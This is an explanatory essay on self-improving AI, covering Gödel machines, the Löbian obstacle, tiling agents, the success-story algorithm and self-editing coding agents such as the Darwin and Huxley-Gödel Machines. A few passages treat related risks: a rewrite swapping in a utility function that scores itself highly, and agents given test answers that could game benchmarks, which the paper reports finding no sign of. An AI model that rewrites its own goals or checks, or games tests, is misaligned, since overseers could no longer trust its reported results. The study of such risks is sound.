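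Schmidhuber writes that the constants in Levin's method and in related algorithms by Hutter are typically far greater than $10^{1000}$. Those algorithms can never reduce these constants, because their search methods are fixed. A Gödel machine can replace its searcher with a faster one, but it has to use its initial searcher to find the first proof that a replacement is better. Designers can help by adding useful theorems to the axioms, so the machine doesn't have to prove them. Schmidhuber leaves open which theorems to add.

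Later proofs may come much sooner. If the first rewrite keeps the searcher, it can spend half its time on techniques that begin with the one that worked and the other half on new ones. If the next proof needs the old 10 instructions followed by two more, building on the old technique reduces the constant from $16^{12}$, or about 280 trillion, to $2 \times 16^2 = 512$.

### What "globally optimal" means

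At hour 100, the program would earn more from B than from A. But if it would need 100 more hours to find B, switching to A is globally optimal under the theorem, because A is better than continuing with this searcher. A slower searcher makes the test easier to pass. If the searcher would never find anything, continuing would be worth only 4,500 points, compared with 9,000 for a rewrite that just ended the search and returned the program to full-time work, so even that rewrite would be globally optimal. The word "globally" refers to everything the machine would otherwise go on to do, which may not include finding the best rewrite.

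The result is also relative to the utility function. In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), Steunebrink and Schmidhuber warn that a badly chosen utility function gives the machine reason to turn itself into a poor program. Like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, the machine keeps its present goal, which is useful only if that goal is right. The machine can also change its axioms, since they are part of its software, and Zhang and colleagues point out that only its own judgement protects them.

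The machine also never adopts an improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and some of these may be target theorems. Schmidhuber accepts that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves any target theorem. In practice, limited time and memory will rule out many more improvements than Gödel's limit does.

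Rice's theorem implies that any automatic check that always finishes will either accept some false improvements or miss some real ones. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show how to construct, for any such check, a candidate that it misjudges. The candidate runs the check on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. A Gödel machine with true axioms never accepts a false improvement, so it must miss some real ones.

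Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much with a rewrite either if no proof of its usefulness exists. This is too strong, because engineers often adopt changes they have tested but could not prove useful. A Gödel machine can also use test results, by copying them into its proofs as observed facts, but it needs axioms relating past results to future ones. If rewrite B earns 12 points in a trial hour, the program can conclude little about the next 800 hours unless its axioms imply that the tasks will stay much the same.

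Even a proved improvement may not change which problems the machine can solve. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes proving that a rewrite raises utility from proving that the agent can now decide questions that were beyond its available computing resources. A program can become much faster without being able to compute anything it could not already have computed with enough time.

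### Attempts to build one

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber found three obstacles when they tried to implement the design. The utility function adds up rewards over future time steps, which is awkward to program. The target theorem contains the switchbit but not its connection to *switchprog*. It was also unclear how the machine's memory should represent the environment, the probabilities, the rewards and the machine's lifetime.

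Their solution uses continuations, a concept from programming languages. A continuation is an explicit record of what a program will do next, such as "do A, then do C if B is true and D if it is not". Since every instruction takes time, a record of future instructions also represents the future. The revised target theorem compares two continuations:

$$u_{\bar{s}}\big(s, \{\text{wait until } t;\ \text{switchprog}\}\big) > u_{\bar{s}}\big(s, \{\text{scheduler}\}\big)$$

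The scheduler divides time between the solver and the searcher, so the right side is the value of carrying on as usual from state $s$. Both sides use the utility function from the present state, $\bar{s}$. If the machine took the utility function from $s$ instead, a rewrite could replace that function with one that gave the rewrite a high score.

They describe two ways to look for a rewrite that satisfies this formula. The machine can generate theorems from its axioms until one matches, as in the original design. Or it can start with a candidate, such as a standard code optimization, and run both continuations on a copy of its state until it can show which is better or until time $t$ has passed. But running the copies will not settle a comparison that depends on what happens hundreds of hours later.

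By 2011 they had built a virtual machine, a simulated computer on which a program can inspect and change itself as it runs. They argue that adding a proof searcher to an existing program is always harmless, because until the first rewrite the searcher uses only a fixed share of the processing time, say 50%, and a computer twice as fast would make up for it. But the program in the running example has no faster computer, so if it gave half its time to a search that never produced a proof, it would finish with 5,000 points instead of 10,000. To end the search earlier, it would have to prove that ending it was worthwhile.

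Steunebrink described further progress in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. His system, Sleight, divided a program's operation into very small blocks and could interrupt it between any two. On an ordinary desktop computer, a program had about 50 million opportunities a second to inspect itself. It could read and change all its own code. It could easily cripple itself but could not crash the virtual machine.

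Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved. He was still working on the system's internal description of what each of its instructions does. The searcher needs this description as its hardware axioms, so the machine could not yet prove a target theorem without it. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would work, because they are usually designed for facts that do not change during reasoning. Here the facts include the prover's own running state. Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction* to a book on the foundations of general-purpose AI describes a later chapter by Steunebrink and Schmidhuber as presenting a formal model that is optimal "under certain assumptions".

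Most later work no longer requires proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* calls it "impossible in practice" to prove that most changes are beneficial overall, and its system tests changes instead. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with statistical evidence of improvement. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026), which Schmidhuber himself co-authored, uses scores on programming tasks.

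Automated theorem provers have become far more powerful since Schmidhuber proposed the design, so long proofs are easier to find. But a better prover does not supply true axioms about an uncertain environment, and a proof about rewrite B would still need an upper bound on the value of searching further.

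## Trusting a successor that also relies on proofs

A Gödel machine adopts a rewrite only if it can prove that switching beats everything its search would otherwise lead to. Fallenstein and Soares study a design with a lower standard, under which a candidate rewrite only has to match a default action. But a program of this design still runs into a logical problem when it tries to hand control to a successor that works the same way.

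### A suggester and a verifier

The agent has a fallback policy, which picks a default action such as doing nothing, and a suggester, which tries to find something better by any method its designers choose. A verifier checks the suggester's proposals. The agent makes only one observation, $o$, and takes only one action, $a$, which keeps the mathematics simple. The action includes both what the agent does to the world and the internal state it leaves itself in, so rewriting its code, leaving its code alone and moving a robot arm are all actions of the same kind.

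The suggester returns either an error or an action with a formal proof of the target theorem

$$EU(o,a) \ge EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o))$$

where $EU$ is expected utility and $\pi_{fb}(o)$ is the fallback action after observation $o$. The proof has to follow from a formal theory $T$, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it takes the fallback action. It needs a definition of expected utility in the formal language, but it never has to calculate the figure for any action.

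For the program with 1,000 hours, the fallback could be to keep doing its job, which is worth 10,000 points. Suppose the suggester produces rewrite A with a proof that A will bring the total to 10,945. The verifier accepts it. The verifier does not check rewrites B and C, or how the suggester found A, which could have been by a lucky guess. A bad suggester can waste time, but it cannot make the verifier accept a harmful action as long as the theorems of $T$ are true and the definition of expected utility is right.

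The agent therefore needs no list of options, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best one. The verifier would accept A even though B is better, and it would accept a rewrite that gained only one point, or none. Fallenstein and Soares relate the design to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's aim of a machine that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The suggester is meant to make the machine beneficial, and the verifier and a harmless fallback are meant to keep it from being destructive.

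### Approving a successor of the same design

Suppose A leaves the suggester and verifier in place, so the successor can keep improving. If the successor made no further changes, it would finish with 10,945 points. But it will take any action that its own suggester can prove acceptable, and by Vinge's principle the program usually has to approve the successor without knowing what that action will be.

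Fallenstein and Soares write the value of an action that installs a successor with policy $\pi'$ as

$$EU(o,a) = P'(*)\,EU'_* + \sum_{o'} P'(o')\,EU'(o',\pi'(o'))$$

Here $o'$ is the successor's next observation and $P'(o')$ is its probability. The term with the asterisk covers cases in which something interferes with the agent's workings, so that it no longer simply observes and acts. The program can prove the target theorem for A if it can prove two things:

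- If the successor followed its own fallback policy, the result would be at least as good as the program's present fallback. For A, this means comparing 10,945 points with 10,000.
- Whatever the successor does will be at least as good as its own fallback.

The comparison of fallbacks is a matter of arithmetic. The claim about the successor's actual behaviour looks just as easy, because the successor has a verifier:

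1. By reading the successor's code, the program can prove that the successor will take either its fallback action or an action that comes with a valid proof in $T$.
2. If it takes its fallback action, it does exactly as well as its fallback.
3. If it takes another action, $T$ proves that this action is at least as good as the fallback.
4. Whatever $T$ proves is true, so the action is at least as good as the fallback.

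A designer who trusts $T$ would accept step 4, and would use the same argument to justify building the agent in the first place. The program, however, has to derive step 4 inside $T$. It cannot check the successor's proof, because the successor has not found it yet. It needs a general principle for every relevant statement $\varphi$:

$$\Box\varphi \to \varphi$$

In words, if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true. Suppose $T$ contains this principle for every statement, including "0 = 1". Since $T$ also proves that 0 does not equal 1, it can prove that it never proves "0 = 1", which means it proves its own consistency. Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this strength cannot do this, so $T$ must be inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including that wiping the disk is at least as good as the fallback.

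Limiting the principle to statements about the successor's actions does not help. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove "if $\varphi$ has a proof, then $\varphi$ is true" only when it can already prove $\varphi$. To prove the principle for every action the successor might take, $T$ would have to prove that every such action is at least as good as the fallback, which would make the fallback the worst policy possible.

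Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. A program with a consistent theory cannot use the four-step argument to approve a successor with the same theory, even an exact copy of itself.

An agent that builds a helper only to find proofs has a similar problem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own formal system. When the assistant reports that it has proved the statement the machine needs before it may act, the machine learns only that a proof exists. It still has to get the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. If the proof is too long to write out, the machine cannot act.

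The same obstacle affects formal logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and computer scientists use to model agents. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics become inconsistent once their sentences can refer to themselves, and proposes two that avoid the obstacle.

### The procrastination paradox

Unlimited trust would be dangerous, as the following example shows. An agent's only goal is to have a certain button pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will be in the same situation at the next step, with the same code.

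Fallenstein and Soares suppose that this agent trusts its own future proofs. It reasons that if it does nothing now, at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that it can safely wait longer. It concludes that the button will be pressed in both cases, so it does nothing now. It reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button.

In their model, the fallback action is to press the button, which is worth 1. Doing nothing is worth whatever the agent gets at the next step. The four-step argument shows that doing nothing is at least as good as pressing, so the verifier accepts it.

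Doing nothing counts here as a self-modification whose successor is an identical copy. An agent that trusts every successor of its own design will approve this copy at every step. An agent that uses plain ZFC cannot prove that doing nothing is acceptable, so it falls back on pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox. A solution to both problems has to let the agent accept good successors without trusting them so much that it can leave its task to them forever.

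The paradox extends beyond agents that use proofs. Fallenstein and Soares write that almost the same paradox affects a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities to try to avoid the Löbian obstacle.

A known deadline would block the informal reasoning, because the program with 1,000 hours would have no successor to leave the button to in its last hour. But a theory that fully trusts itself is inconsistent with or without a deadline, so the program still could not rely on the theory's proofs.

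### Whether the obstacle stops a Gödel machine

Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines have the same problem. They describe a Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to continue as the same kind of agent. It cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent, so it has no guarantee that a successor Gödel machine with the same axioms will make good rewrites later. It could restrict itself to successors with weaker axioms, but Fallenstein and Soares consider this undesirable.

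The fallback causes a further problem because a Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on. If its axioms were inconsistent, it could prove anything, so it might later accept any rewrite, including, by luck, the best one possible. The machine cannot rule this out because it cannot prove that its axioms are consistent, so carrying on might turn out better than any particular rewrite it is considering.

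Schmidhuber's lever example suggests a partial reply. If pressing the lever is the only thing that will ever bring reward, a machine that starts pressing now gets as much reward as any program could, and no later rewrite can recover the presses lost by waiting. The machine can prove this without trusting anything its searcher might accept later. If the rewrite also deletes the searcher, the successor will produce no proofs that need trusting.

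So the obstacle does not rule out every rewrite, but this reply works only when the program has a firm upper limit on what it could earn by carrying on. It has no such limit when it evaluates B, because some undiscovered rewrite might earn far more. There is also good reason to keep the searcher if the program is meant to keep improving.

### Theories that weaken with each rewrite

One way to avoid the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be ZFC. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus axioms stating that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ be $T_1$ plus the same axioms about $T_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, because $T_7$ contains the principle that step 4 requires. That successor can approve one that uses $T_5$.

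After seven rewrites, the agent is left with ZFC and cannot approve any more successors in this way. Fallenstein and Soares do not find this satisfactory, though they think it may lead to better ideas. To show that all the theories are consistent, they assume that a certain very large infinite set exists. Logicians usually make the same assumption to prove that ZFC is consistent.

The limit is less serious for an agent with a deadline. If the program could make at most one rewrite an hour, it could start with $T_{1000}$ and never run out of theories. Its successors would keep all of ZFC, which is enough for most reasoning about speed and memory, and would lose only axioms about the reliability of other theories in the sequence. If doing nothing also counts as a rewrite, every decision uses up a theory, so the starting number would have to be much higher, though still finite. No starting number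 is high enough for an agent that may run forever.

### Unlimited rewrites for some statements

In separate work in 2013, Fallenstein constructed an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements and in which each theory can partly trust the next. An agent can move from $T_1$ to $T_2$ to $T_3$ and so on without running out of theories. The trust covers statements that something holds at every time, where a computer can check each time separately. If the environment is computable, one example is "for every time $t$, the AI does not destroy the world up to time $t$". If such a statement is false, a check at some time will show it.

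The statement "Someone will eventually press the button" has a different form. If it is false, no check at any particular time will show this, because someone might still press the button later. The sequence therefore does not let an agent trust its successor's proof of the statement.

A comparison between two actions involves utility over an endless future, so it does not seem to have the required form either. Fallenstein and Soares convert it into that form by discounting. Suppose that the utility at each step is between 0 and 1, and that step $t$ has weight $\gamma_t$, with weights that add up to a finite total. Action $a$ is then at least as good as the fallback exactly when, for all whole numbers $m$ and $n$,

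$$\sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma_t\,EU(o,a,t) + \sum_{t=m+1}^{\infty}\gamma_t \;\ge\; \sum_{t=0}^{n}\gamma_t\,EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o),t)$$

The left side counts the action's expected utility up to step $m$ and assumes the maximum utility of 1 at every later step. The right side counts the fallback's expected utility up to step $n$ and nothing after that. Although this comparison favors the action, an action worse than the fallback would still fail it once $m$ and $n$ were large enough. A computer can check the comparison for each pair of $m$ and $n$, so each agent in the sequence can trust the next one's proofs about which actions are acceptable.

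This works only if the expected utilities, the weights and their total are all computable. The agent must also care less about events the further they are in the future. An agent that wants the button pressed but does not care when does not meet the second condition.

### Changing what permits an action

Weaver lets every agent keep the same formal system and changes what counts as permission to act. He adds a symbol for "assertible", meaning that a statement has a perfect rational justification. From a statement $A$, the system can infer "$A$ is assertible", but it has no general rule for inferring $A$ from "$A$ is assertible". The system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, and it is consistent if the axioms of arithmetic he starts from are true.

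The machine also follows a new rule that if $A$ permits an action, then "$A$ is assertible" permits it too. When the assistant reports a proof of $A$, the machine can infer that $A$ is assertible and may then act without checking the proof. The designers have in effect used this rule to supply the trust that the theory could not justify by itself.

A successor that acts on its own is harder to approve, because the first agent has to vouch in advance for all the successor's decisions. Weaver requires the first agent to prove that if it acts, "the goal will be reached" is assertible $\kappa_1$ times, as in "it is assertible that it is assertible that...". Each later agent needs one level fewer than the agent before it, and the sequence never ends.

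Ordinary whole numbers cannot fall forever without going below zero, so $\kappa_1$ has no definite value. Weaver suggests thinking of it as some unspecified, very large number. He admits the approach is nonstandard, and doubts that the problem as usually posed has any standard solution. He also mentions the simpler option of letting the second agent prove theorems but not act. For a program that rewrites itself, this could mean putting some of its code off limits.

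### Tiling agents

A property of an agent "tiles" if it repeats from one version of the agent to the next, as a tile pattern repeats across a floor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines a set of properties as tiling if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. One version of an agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify that other version when given the chance. Trust in this sense always depends on which modifications are possible.

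The agents maximise expected utility instead of looking for proofs about their actions. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The agents use updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what its earlier self would have wanted to commit to.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy in a single calculation. If its utility depends only on how it behaves and not on how it thinks, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, since it can get the same result by choosing the behaviour directly. Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because the agent settles every decision at once and so has no real need to trust a later version of itself.

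Another version chooses each action when the situation arises, and may fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, an agent has to press a red or a green button on two occasions and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets \$10 for pressing green twice, \$5 for pressing red twice and nothing for pressing one of each. It will press red if it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red. An agent with such coordination problems has a reason to rewrite itself, so Demski and colleagues have to assume that these problems do not arise.

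Their main theorem concerns this second version. Suppose that at hour 0 the program considers a patch that would make it stop searching at hour 500. It could instead leave that decision until hour 500. The theorem shows that the patch is worth no more to the program than the best action that leaves its code alone. In outline, the proof runs as follows:

1. Installing the patch is worth as much as pretending to install it, given that the program will stop searching at hour 500 anyway. This is a fairness assumption.
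2. That is worth no more than the best possible combination of an action now and an action at hour 500.
3. The program expects to do at least as well by letting a calculation pick the second action of that combination, without knowing which action the calculation will pick.
4. The best action at hour 500 is the same whether the program considers it separately or as part of the combination.
5. The program knows that it will choose at hour 500 by maximising expected utility, so it expects to make this choice without the patch.

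The program only needs to know how it will decide at hour 500, not what it will decide. But step 3 is very demanding, because the program must know the exact value of the best choice, or overestimate it, before it knows which choice that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and think it almost violates Vinge's principle.

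The theorem therefore assumes that the agent has a coherent prior (starting probabilities that are consistent with one another) and is logically omniscient (it already knows everything that follows from its beliefs).

The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues suggest that Christiano and colleagues' framework for self-referential probabilities could make this rigorous. The procrastination paradox reappears in that framework, so it would need to be addressed there too.

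Demski and colleagues would base a more realistic theory on logical induction, a 2016 framework for agents that have not yet worked out all the consequences of their beliefs. Such an agent may begin with almost arbitrary beliefs, which is a serious problem if the agent is updateless, because its plans then depend on its starting beliefs. They outline conditions that might solve this problem but do not prove that the conditions are sufficient.

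### Learning to trust later choices

A 2026 paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption of omniscience. It starts by allowing step 3 to be wrong by a small amount, $\epsilon$, and shows that the error does not grow in the rest of the proof. For example, if utilities range from 0 to 1 and step 3 is wrong by at most 0.03, the agent prefers a self-modification by at most 0.03.

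The agent then faces the same kind of choice repeatedly and learns from the rewards. Under the paper's conditions, its average error tends to zero, as do the average errors in the other steps that relied on omniscience. The agent's average preference for modifying itself therefore disappears in the long run.

A low average error can hide serious early mistakes. If the agent made an error of 1 in each of the first 100 rounds and none afterwards, its average error would be 0.1 after 1,000 rounds and 0.001 after 100,000. The theorem allows this and does not state how quickly the average must fall. A program that has time for only a few rewrites may therefore get little benefit from the guarantee.

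This version of the result still assumes that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in another. The paper gives two ways to drop the assumption. The agent can restrict itself to a set of policies that pass an internal check, though the best policy may not be among them, or it can commit to keep trying every combination of ordinary actions, but less and less often.

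Because of the fairness assumption, the agent can learn what a patch is worth by pretending to install it and then acting as the patch would have made it act. Its endless trials therefore don't require irreversible changes, which could damage the agent.

This shortcut would not work for many useful rewrites. Acting as if it had installed a faster planner would not make the program any faster. In both Demski and colleagues' main theorem and the 2026 extension, a self-modification sets what the agent will do in one situation. Rewrite B changes how fast the program works on every task, so neither result covers it.

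### Rewrites the program finds later

The proof-based results can cover candidate actions that nobody has thought of yet. Step 4 applies to every action the successor might propose, so the program can approve the successor without having any of these actions in mind. Each action only has to be expressible in the formal language, and the axioms have to imply enough about its effects.

This may not be enough if a discovery changes how the program understands its situation. In Fallenstein and Soares' model, the definition of expected utility contains essentially everything the agent knows about its environment. If the program finds out that its timer has been counting planning time as sorting time, it may want a successor with different axioms. It would then also need a reason to trust the new axioms, which the old ones may not provide.

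The tiling theorems are more limited. Demski and colleagues assume that the set of actions is fixed and that each self-modification has known effects and is certain to work. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* assumes finite sets of actions, whose values the agent learns by repeated trials. Its theorem does not cover adding an action discovered halfway through, for which the agent would have no record. Both papers give conditions under which an agent has no reason to change itself, so they offer little guidance to a program that has just found rewrite B and must decide whether to install it.

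## Trying changes out and keeping those that work

A program that has found rewrite B could install it, measure how fast it earns points, and return to its old code if the rate falls. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) turned this idea into a general procedure six years before Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine. Newer systems test each new version on a set of tasks, and most of them keep the old version too.

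### One life and a stack of changes

The success-story algorithm is for an agent whose clock never resets. Time spent on learning counts against the agent, and it can't go back to see how another choice would have turned out.

Before changing part of its policy, the agent saves the old part on a stack, a store from which it removes the newest item first. Below the saved parts is a tag that records the time and the total reward so far. At later checkpoints, the agent keeps its newest changes only if

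$$\frac{R(t)-R(t')}{t-t'} > \frac{R(t)-R(t'')}{t-t''}$$

where $R(t)$ is the total reward at the present time $t$, $t'$ is the time of the newest tag, and $t''$ is the time of the tag below it, or 0 if there is none. In other words, reward must have come in faster since the newest changes than since the previous surviving ones. If it has not, the agent restores the policy it had at $t'$, removes the tag and applies the same test to the next tag down.

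Suppose the program checks its progress every 100 hours and then makes a change, which takes 10 hours. It starts out earning 10 points an hour. Change 1, at hour 100, raises this to 12, and change 2, at hour 200, lowers it to 11. At hour 300 the program undoes change 2 and makes change 3, which raises its earnings from 12 to 15.

| Hour | Total points | Change under test | Points per hour since that change | Points per hour since the tag below, or since hour 0 | Result |
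|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2,080 | 1 | 10.8 | 10.4 | Keep |
| 300 | 3,070 | 2 | 9.9 | 10.35 | Undo |
| 300 | 3,070 | 1 | 10.35 | 10.23 | Keep |
| 400 | 4,420 | 3 | 13.5 | 11.4 | Keep |

The rates include the 10 hours that each change took, so a change has to make up for that time. They also include everything that happened after the change. Change 1 passes only narrowly at hour 300 because the poor results of change 2 lower its rate. Later improvements that a change made possible also raise its rate.

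The timing of the checks therefore matters. Change 2 might have been a timer that slowed the program slightly but helped it find change 3. If the program had skipped the check at hour 300 and made change 3 with the timer in place, again reaching 15 points an hour, its rate at hour 400 would have been 11.7 since change 2 and 11.4 since change 1. Changes 2 and 3 would both have survived. No waiting time suits every change, so Schmidhuber and colleagues let the agent's policy influence when the next check happens.

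The agent has only one history from which to judge each change. It may keep a bad change because its tasks happened to get easier afterward, or discard a good one because reward keeps falling whatever it does. The algorithm's judgments are provisional, so a change that has passed many checks can still fail the next one.

In one experiment, an agent searched for programs that would take it to increasingly difficult goals in a maze. It used a form of Levin's universal search, and after each success it raised the probability of the instructions that had worked. Adding the success-story algorithm, which undid some of these changes as time passed without new rewards, cut the total search from 1.82 million steps to 873,000. The agent ended with 63 surviving changes, compared with 996 when it kept them all. Undoing changes helped, for example, after the agent reached the fifth goal. It had come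 to favour that goal's shortest solution so strongly that it was slow to find the sixth, and the search sped up after the algorithm undid some of the changes responsible.

In another experiment, the policy included an instruction for changing itself, so the agent could alter how often and where it modified itself. It had to learn a series of functions that ended with $(x+y-z)^8$. It mastered the last one after about 100 million trials, whereas random search would have needed about $10^{17}$. The undo rule was not the only reason for this, because the tasks became harder gradually and the agent could build on what it had learned. Of about 500,000 self-modifications, roughly 200 were still in place at the end.

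The agent in that experiment had 50 program cells, each with seven possible values. That allows about $1.8 \times 10^{42}$ programs, far too many to list, but the agent could not add an eighth instruction.

### Coding agents that edit their own code

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The model does much of the reasoning, but ordinary code determines what instructions it receives, which tools it can use and how many attempts it makes. Improving that code is a programming task, so the agent can work on it.

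The language model makes the search very different from changing bytes at random. Without a list of possible changes, the model can read a record of a failed task, suggest a reason for the failure and write a working change hundreds of characters long. The agent then runs the new version on test tasks, and the results affect which version it edits next and what it tries.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison published one such system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, in 2025. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes its loop. The system tests its agents and puts the best one in charge of the next change. One part of that agent studies the archive of earlier results and proposes an improvement, another part writes the code, and a separate check follows. The same agent solves the tasks and edits the code, and it can edit all of its own Python code.

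Because the system always builds on the highest scorer, it may miss a change that lowers the score at first but leads to something better. Some agents don't work in rounds. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, can return to any working agent it has produced, including weak ones. Its archive starts with a single agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. A round on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks from real software projects, goes as follows:

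1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt another 140.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score.

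The choice of parent is random but favours agents with high scores and few children. An agent that solves a share $\alpha_i$ of its tasks and has $n_i$ working children gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

The chance of picking an agent is its weight divided by the total weight of the archive. Suppose the archive holds one agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children, another that solves 40% and has none, and a third that solves 20% and has none. The system picks them with probabilities of 24%, 65% and 11%. The second agent is more likely to be picked than the best one because the system has already built on the best one four times.

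After 80 rounds, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on 50 tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The new agents could view files by line and replace short passages of text. They could also make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose the best one. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a system that rejected every decline would have discarded them.

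*Darwin Gödel Machine* also tests versions with parts of the design removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress. When the original agent made every edit, the system improved early and then slowed. In the full system, 51% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent did the editing. This suggests the agents had become better at changing themselves as well as at the test tasks.

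The evidence for the exact gaps is weaker. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar results, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but a SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about \$22,000, which made it too expensive to repeat many times. Runs without self-improvement or without the archive cost about \$10,000 each, so greater spending may explain part of the full system's lead.

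The improvements also carried over to other language models to very different degrees. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5%. But the agent that had improved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini gained little from its changes when it used either Claude model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 36.8%, compared with 35.6% for the original agent. Many of those changes may have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini.

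The prompt for o1 includes the official tests for the failed task, which the agent never sees. A proposal could therefore have given the agent answers to particular tests. *Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that a manual inspection of the logs and changes found no sign of this. Gains on other benchmarks also count against it. For example, the best SWE-bench agent solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, about twice the original agent's score.

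For the program with 1,000 hours left, two weeks is about a third of its remaining time. If it spent those 336 hours on such a search and earned nothing, it would then need to earn more than 15 points an hour to beat the 10,000 it would have earned without searching. If its earnings rose in proportion to the SWE-bench score, from 10 to 25 points an hour, it would finish with 16,600 points. These figures leave out running costs, which were higher for the better agents.

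### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the search chooses a parent. Wang and colleagues noticed that a high-scoring agent may produce poor successors, while a weaker one starts a line that keeps improving. They judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. Their estimate is the share of tests that the whole clade has passed:

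$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tests taken by } a \text{ and its descendants}}$$

CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity. Suppose that agents P and Q have two children each and that every agent has taken 20 tests.

| Agent | Own passes | Children's passes | Own score | Clade estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 6 and 6 | 60% | 40% |
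| Q | 8 | 12 and 16 | 40% | 60% |

A search guided by agents' own scores would pick P over Q, but Q has the higher clade estimate. A new agent has no descendants, so its clade estimate is based only on its own results and is no better than an ordinary score.

For each agent, the system draws a random number from a distribution centred near the agent's estimate, and it edits the agent with the highest draw. It can therefore choose an agent that doesn't have the highest estimate. The distribution is wide for clades with few tests, which gives them a chance of being selected. As the budget runs out, the distributions narrow and the system concentrates on the clades that have done best.

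The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent straight away on at least 10 tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine decides after every test whether to run another one or create a new agent. It creates an agent when $N^{0.6}$ is at least as large as the number of agents, where $N$ is the number of tests so far. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800, so it does not create agents much faster than it can evaluate them. The Huxley-Gödel Machine can also stop testing an agent that keeps failing.

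### A theorem about perfect estimates

The true CMP of an agent is the score that its best descendant can be expected to have when the search ends:

$$\mathrm{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right]$$

where $C(a)$ is the agent's clade at the end and $U$ is the score. This is the form for a search that can identify the best agent when it finishes. Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the true CMP could make the same choices as a Gödel machine, under these assumptions:

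- only the final agent's score matters;
- tests are repeatable, and their expected results do not depend on when they happen or what came before;
- each self-modification uses one unit of a known budget, and proofs use none;
- the Gödel machine knows the utility function completely.

In this setting, the machine repeatedly chooses whether to build on a parent or on its child, and it can't return to the one it rejects. The value of choosing an agent is therefore the expected score of the final agent descended from it, which is what the true CMP measures. With this value for both agents, the machine could always make the better choice.

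The assumptions remove much of what makes the original problem hard. The theorem does not cover the program with 1,000 hours, because that program earns points throughout its life and loses some whenever it searches. The estimate can also be inaccurate. It averages past results from the clade, whereas the true CMP concerns the best agent the clade will eventually contain. Testing strong agents more often brings the estimate closer to the true CMP, but Wang and colleagues do not prove a limit on the remaining error.

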